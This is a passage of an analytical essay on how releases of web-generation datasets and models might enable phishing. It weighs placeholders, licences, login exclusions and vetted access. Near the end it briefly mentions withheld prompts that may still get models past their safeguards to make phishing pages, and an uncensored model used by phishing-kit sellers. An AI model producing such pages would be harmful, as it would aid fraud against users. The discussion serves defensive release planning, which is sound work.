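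Placeholders could matter more for a small credit union that is barely covered in the model's training data. A model that wasn't trained on the credit union's login page can't reliably reproduce the design from the name alone. But the real page is public, so an attacker can take a screenshot in seconds and give it to the model. Placeholders then protect only against attackers who don't bother to do this or whose model can't accept images.

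None of the releases described here compares models trained with and without placeholders to see which makes better phishing pages. Lai and colleagues come closest, comparing training on invented pages with training on real ones. They trained two small models on 4,000 examples from each source, rewarding each model when its page matched the target's layout and style. They scored the results by the percentage of questions about the generated pages that were answered correctly.

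| Model | Before training | After invented pages | After real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 72.38% | 74.16% | 74.98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 75.94% | 76.01% | 76.47% |

Invented pages gave most of the benefit for the smaller model, and neither source helped the larger one much. This suggests researchers may not lose much by using invented pages, at least on this test. But the test came from Web2Code, so it probably suited the invented pages, and Lai and colleagues note that its pages are fairly simple. The two datasets also differ in far more than their brands, and the comparison did not test phishing.

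To test placeholders directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on a dataset with real brands and the other on the same dataset with placeholders. They would then ask both models for pages imitating famous and little-known organisations, with and without a screenshot, and measure separately how closely each page resembles the real one and how well it works. They should also compare the models on legitimate login pages, in case training with placeholders makes a model worse at building them. I expect the biggest difference for little-known organisations without a screenshot, and almost none when the models can see the real page.

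### Test sets, training sets and finished models

Wu and colleagues argue that MobileForge adds little risk because it is a test set, not a generator or a collection of training examples. They also say it doesn't make malicious copies easier to produce than they already are with existing models. This is mostly convincing because the set has only 309 screens, though people can still train on a public test set, whether or not its licence and the law allow it.

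Besides the test itself, the release includes the code from all 174 test runs, in which six models each tried to rebuild the 29 apps as web projects. One of those apps is Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, so the download contains six ready-made imitations of a service that criminals have a financial reason to copy.

The imitations are unlikely to be very useful to a phisher. Every project compiled, but the Coinbase copies averaged only 2.07 out of 5 for visual likeness, and the researchers captured the original screens without logging in to real accounts. New copies also cost only $0.15 to $2.90 per app on average. Even so, anyone preparing a release should review the model outputs as carefully as the source data. The scores can be published without the complete Coinbase code, although other researchers need some way to check them.

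Wu and colleagues also say that their measures, including visual likeness, provide no information useful for malicious purposes, which is too strong, because a ranking of models by how closely they copy an app is useful to anyone who wants a copy. The ranking probably helps attackers only a little, since they could try the leading models themselves in an afternoon.

Releasing a trained model is a bigger step. Dou and colleagues trained WebCoder, a 27-billion-parameter model that builds and edits websites, and plan to release it openly. On Vision2Web, a test that includes rebuilding websites from screenshots, it averaged 62.4, compared with 41.1 for the model they started from and 62.5 for the commercial model Claude Opus 4.8. Even though commercial models can already do the same thing, releasing WebCoder could add risk because people can run an open model without a provider's checks.

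Most of WebCoder's improvement seems to have come from finishing more projects. It delivered a running site in 80.3% of tasks, compared with 48.5% for the original model, and every undelivered site scored zero. Among delivered sites, the average visual score works out to about 72 for WebCoder and 75 for the original model. The original may have finished mainly the easier tasks, so this doesn't show that training made the copies worse. Reliability also matters for misuse, since many of the phishing pages that Ji and colleagues tested looked complete but saved nothing.

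*UI2Code^N* (2025) collected web pages for training, discarded those with sensitive personal data, and released only the trained model, for research. Withholding the screenshots and code is a sensible way to avoid redistributing other people's work. However, the model is much more useful to someone who wants to copy a login page than the training data would have been.

### Pages behind a login

Several teams leave out pages that require an account. *Video2Code* uses invented pages and public websites, and excludes pages that require a login or payment. Its recordings show reversible actions such as clicking, scrolling and entering text. For WebIGBench, the researchers visited public landing pages without logging in, then inspected every screenshot and removed any personal details.

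These rules protect the people whose names, messages or balances would otherwise appear in the data. They don't ban login pages, since anyone can see a bank's sign-in form without reaching the customer records behind it. A dataset can therefore follow the rules fully and still contain thousands of sign-in forms.

The rule mostly excludes real account pages, including dashboards. That could make a model slightly worse at building them, but it offers little protection against investment fraud, because fraudsters often invent their platforms and don't need to match a real page, and because honest developers publish many dashboard templates.

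To exclude sign-in forms as well, researchers would have to remove every page with a password field. Models would still learn the form from other sources, such as programming tutorials, and honest developers would lose examples of a page they constantly need. Replacing the brand and keeping the form seems a better compromise, provided nobody presents it as a strong defence against phishing.

### Removal on request

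Website owners may object to being in a dataset even when their pages are public. *Masking by Design* (Otmazgin, Nahum and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that owners can opt out of. The team works at the website-building company Wix and released 9,000 screenshots of homepages built on its platform, with boxes marking buttons, menus and other parts. Owners can ask for their homepage to be removed through the dataset's Hugging Face page, and the next version leaves it out.

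Each numbered version of the dataset lists its pages, so researchers can state which version they used. If pages were removed without a new version number, nobody could tell whether a new model scored higher because it was better or because the test set had changed. Removing one of the 5,000 test pages changes the test set by only 0.02%.

The release also leaves out web addresses, page text and code. This makes it a poor source for teaching a model to write websites, although it contains 997 examples of login bars and 1,026 input fields. Leaving out the code is a stronger precaution than changing the names in it, but a dataset for code generation has to include code. This release can omit it because the researchers study how models recognise parts of a picture.

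Removing a page from the dataset doesn't remove it from copies people have already downloaded. The removal offer covers only the 9,000 released pages, but Otmazgin and colleagues collected 136,277 and used most of the rest to train image-recognition models, which they also released. An owner whose page wasn't released has nothing to remove from the dataset, and deleting a screenshot wouldn't change a model already trained on it. The missing addresses may also make it hard for owners to find out that their page is included.

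### What a licence can do

A licence lets people use material on certain conditions. Someone who breaks those conditions may be liable for breach of contract or copyright infringement, depending on the licence and the country. The rights owner normally has to enforce the licence, by asking a host to remove a copy or by going to court. The owners of a research dataset may be a few academics with no legal budget, who would first have to find out that somebody had misused it.

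MobileForge's licence, as Wu and colleagues describe it, forbids commercial reuse of the screenshots and also forbids products that put a new design on the copied apps. They argue that this rules out the most plausible kinds of misuse, such as selling these copies. WebIGBench makes a similar argument for its Creative Commons licence, which bars commercial use and requires people who share adapted versions to keep the same terms.

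The argument works for a company that wants to stay within the law. But phishers already risk prosecution for fraud and usually hide their identity, so a possible copyright claim from a university is unlikely to deter them.

A ban on commercial use can hinder work on safeguards. A security company or a company that runs a site generator might want to use MobileForge's screenshots to test whether its filter recognises copied finance apps. Such companies have lawyers who read licences, so they are more likely than criminals to obey the ban. A licence that bans commercial use could explicitly allow safeguard testing.

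Ownership also complicates enforcement. Wu and colleagues can set terms for their own annotations and software, but other companies own the apps in the screenshots. Those companies can object to a copied logo whatever the dataset's licence says, and the researchers can't give permission on their behalf.

MVT, a tool for finding spyware on phones, has a licence meant to prevent people from using the tool to examine someone else's phone in secret. Its developers adapted an existing open-source licence and added a clause that allows use only with the explicit consent of the person whose data is examined. The clause also covers larger works derived from the software.

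A licence for web-code data could similarly forbid imitating an organisation without its permission. This would address the harm more directly than a ban on commercial use, because it would allow the credit union's freelancer and a security company to use the data but forbid a phishing page even if nobody profited from it. Enforcement would still depend on somebody finding the offender, and users would have to read an unfamiliar licence before relying on it.

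Permissive licences put far fewer conditions on use. WebPageBench's software has the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell it if they keep the required notices. The licence has no clause against fraud, though fraud remains illegal, and its copyright permission is irrevocable for people who follow the terms. It suits this release fairly well because the accounts and cards are invented, and developers benefit from running and adapting the tests freely. The photographs keep their own licences, so the Apache License doesn't cover everything in the package.

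A restriction in a paper may not match the terms that come with the files. *Design2Code* promises guidelines on unacceptable uses, but releases its data under ODC-By, a licence that allows free use, sharing and modification with attribution. Unless the authors make the guidelines a separate condition of access, a user could ignore them and still comply with the licence. Lai and colleagues say in their ethics statement that their dataset is only for academic research, and Dou and colleagues describe the intended uses of their materials. These statements are much weaker than a condition in the licence file. Before publishing, authors should check that the paper, the licence file and the download page all state the same restriction.

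Training a model on the data weakens these controls further. Someone who downloads the model may never see the data's licence, and may be unable to find out which datasets the developers used. The law is unsettled on whether a dataset's conditions carry over to a model, and the answer may vary by country. A licence on the model itself is clearer but no easier to enforce. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid fraud, but BlueKit's sellers used an uncensored version.

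### Datasets of real phishing pages

Placeholders would defeat the purpose of some datasets. Researchers who build phishing detectors need pages that criminals used, with the brand, address and form intact, so those who release such datasets have to decide who gets them.

PhiShark2026's owners vet applicants and can revoke their access. Because they know who has the data, they can trace a breach of the usage terms more easily than they could with anonymous downloads. Vetting takes staff time, and it can shut out students and independent researchers who lack a recognised employer. Revoking access stops future downloads but can't erase copies already downloaded.

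Dalton and colleagues argue for releasing PhreshPhish openly. The case for this is good because shared pages make detectors easier to compare and criminals already trade complete kits. An attacker could use the data to train a detector and then adjust new pages until they get past it. That risk is real, but it seems smaller than the burden of making every research team collect its own pages.

Ji and colleagues withdraw their full prompts and generated pages after review. Their prompts are more sensitive than a collection of old phishing pages, because some may still get past models' safeguards. Publishing them would give a beginner much of what the researchers had to work out. But withdrawing them prevents other teams from repeating the same test on newer models to see whether safeguards have improved. Sharing the prompts privately with model developers and vetted researchers would allow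 some of this testing.

### Choosing measures for a release

The right combination of placeholders and usage restrictions depends on what the files contain and how other researchers need to use them. A test set for web agents can use invented accounts throughout, while a dataset for phishing detectors needs examples of real attacks. The table lists the main options.

| Measure | Harm addressed | Cost to research | What remains |
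|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names, accounts and cards | Exposure of personal data; ready-made copies of a brand's page | Work to create them; pages may be less realistic | Models still learn the form, and users can add a real brand |
| Replacement images with recorded licences | Copyright claims over pictures | Time to find images and check licences | Layout, text and logos may still belong to others |
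| No pages that require a login | Exposure of private accounts | Few real dashboards or account pages | Public sign-in forms |
| Screenshots without code | Direct training in writing the pages | No use for training code generators on its own | A capable model can write code from the screenshots |
| Removal on request, with numbered versions | Continued distribution against an owner's wishes | Small changes between versions; staff time | Earlier downloads and trained models |
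| Research-only or non-commercial licence | Commercial reuse by companies that follow licences | May exclude security companies and site generators | Criminals can ignore it; its reach over trained models is unclear |
| Licence that forbids unauthorised imitation | Impersonation, whether or not for profit | Unfamiliar terms that users must check | Somebody still has to find and pursue offenders |
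| Vetted access that owners can revoke | Anonymous downloads of sensitive material | Delay, staff time and exclusion of some researchers | Copies that approved users keep or pass on |
| Withheld prompts and generated pages | Reuse of working attack material | Others can't repeat the study exactly | Attackers can write their own prompts |
| Advice to filter generated pages | Fake pages from models trained on the data | Little for the dataset's authors | Developers may ignore it, and private users can remove the filter |
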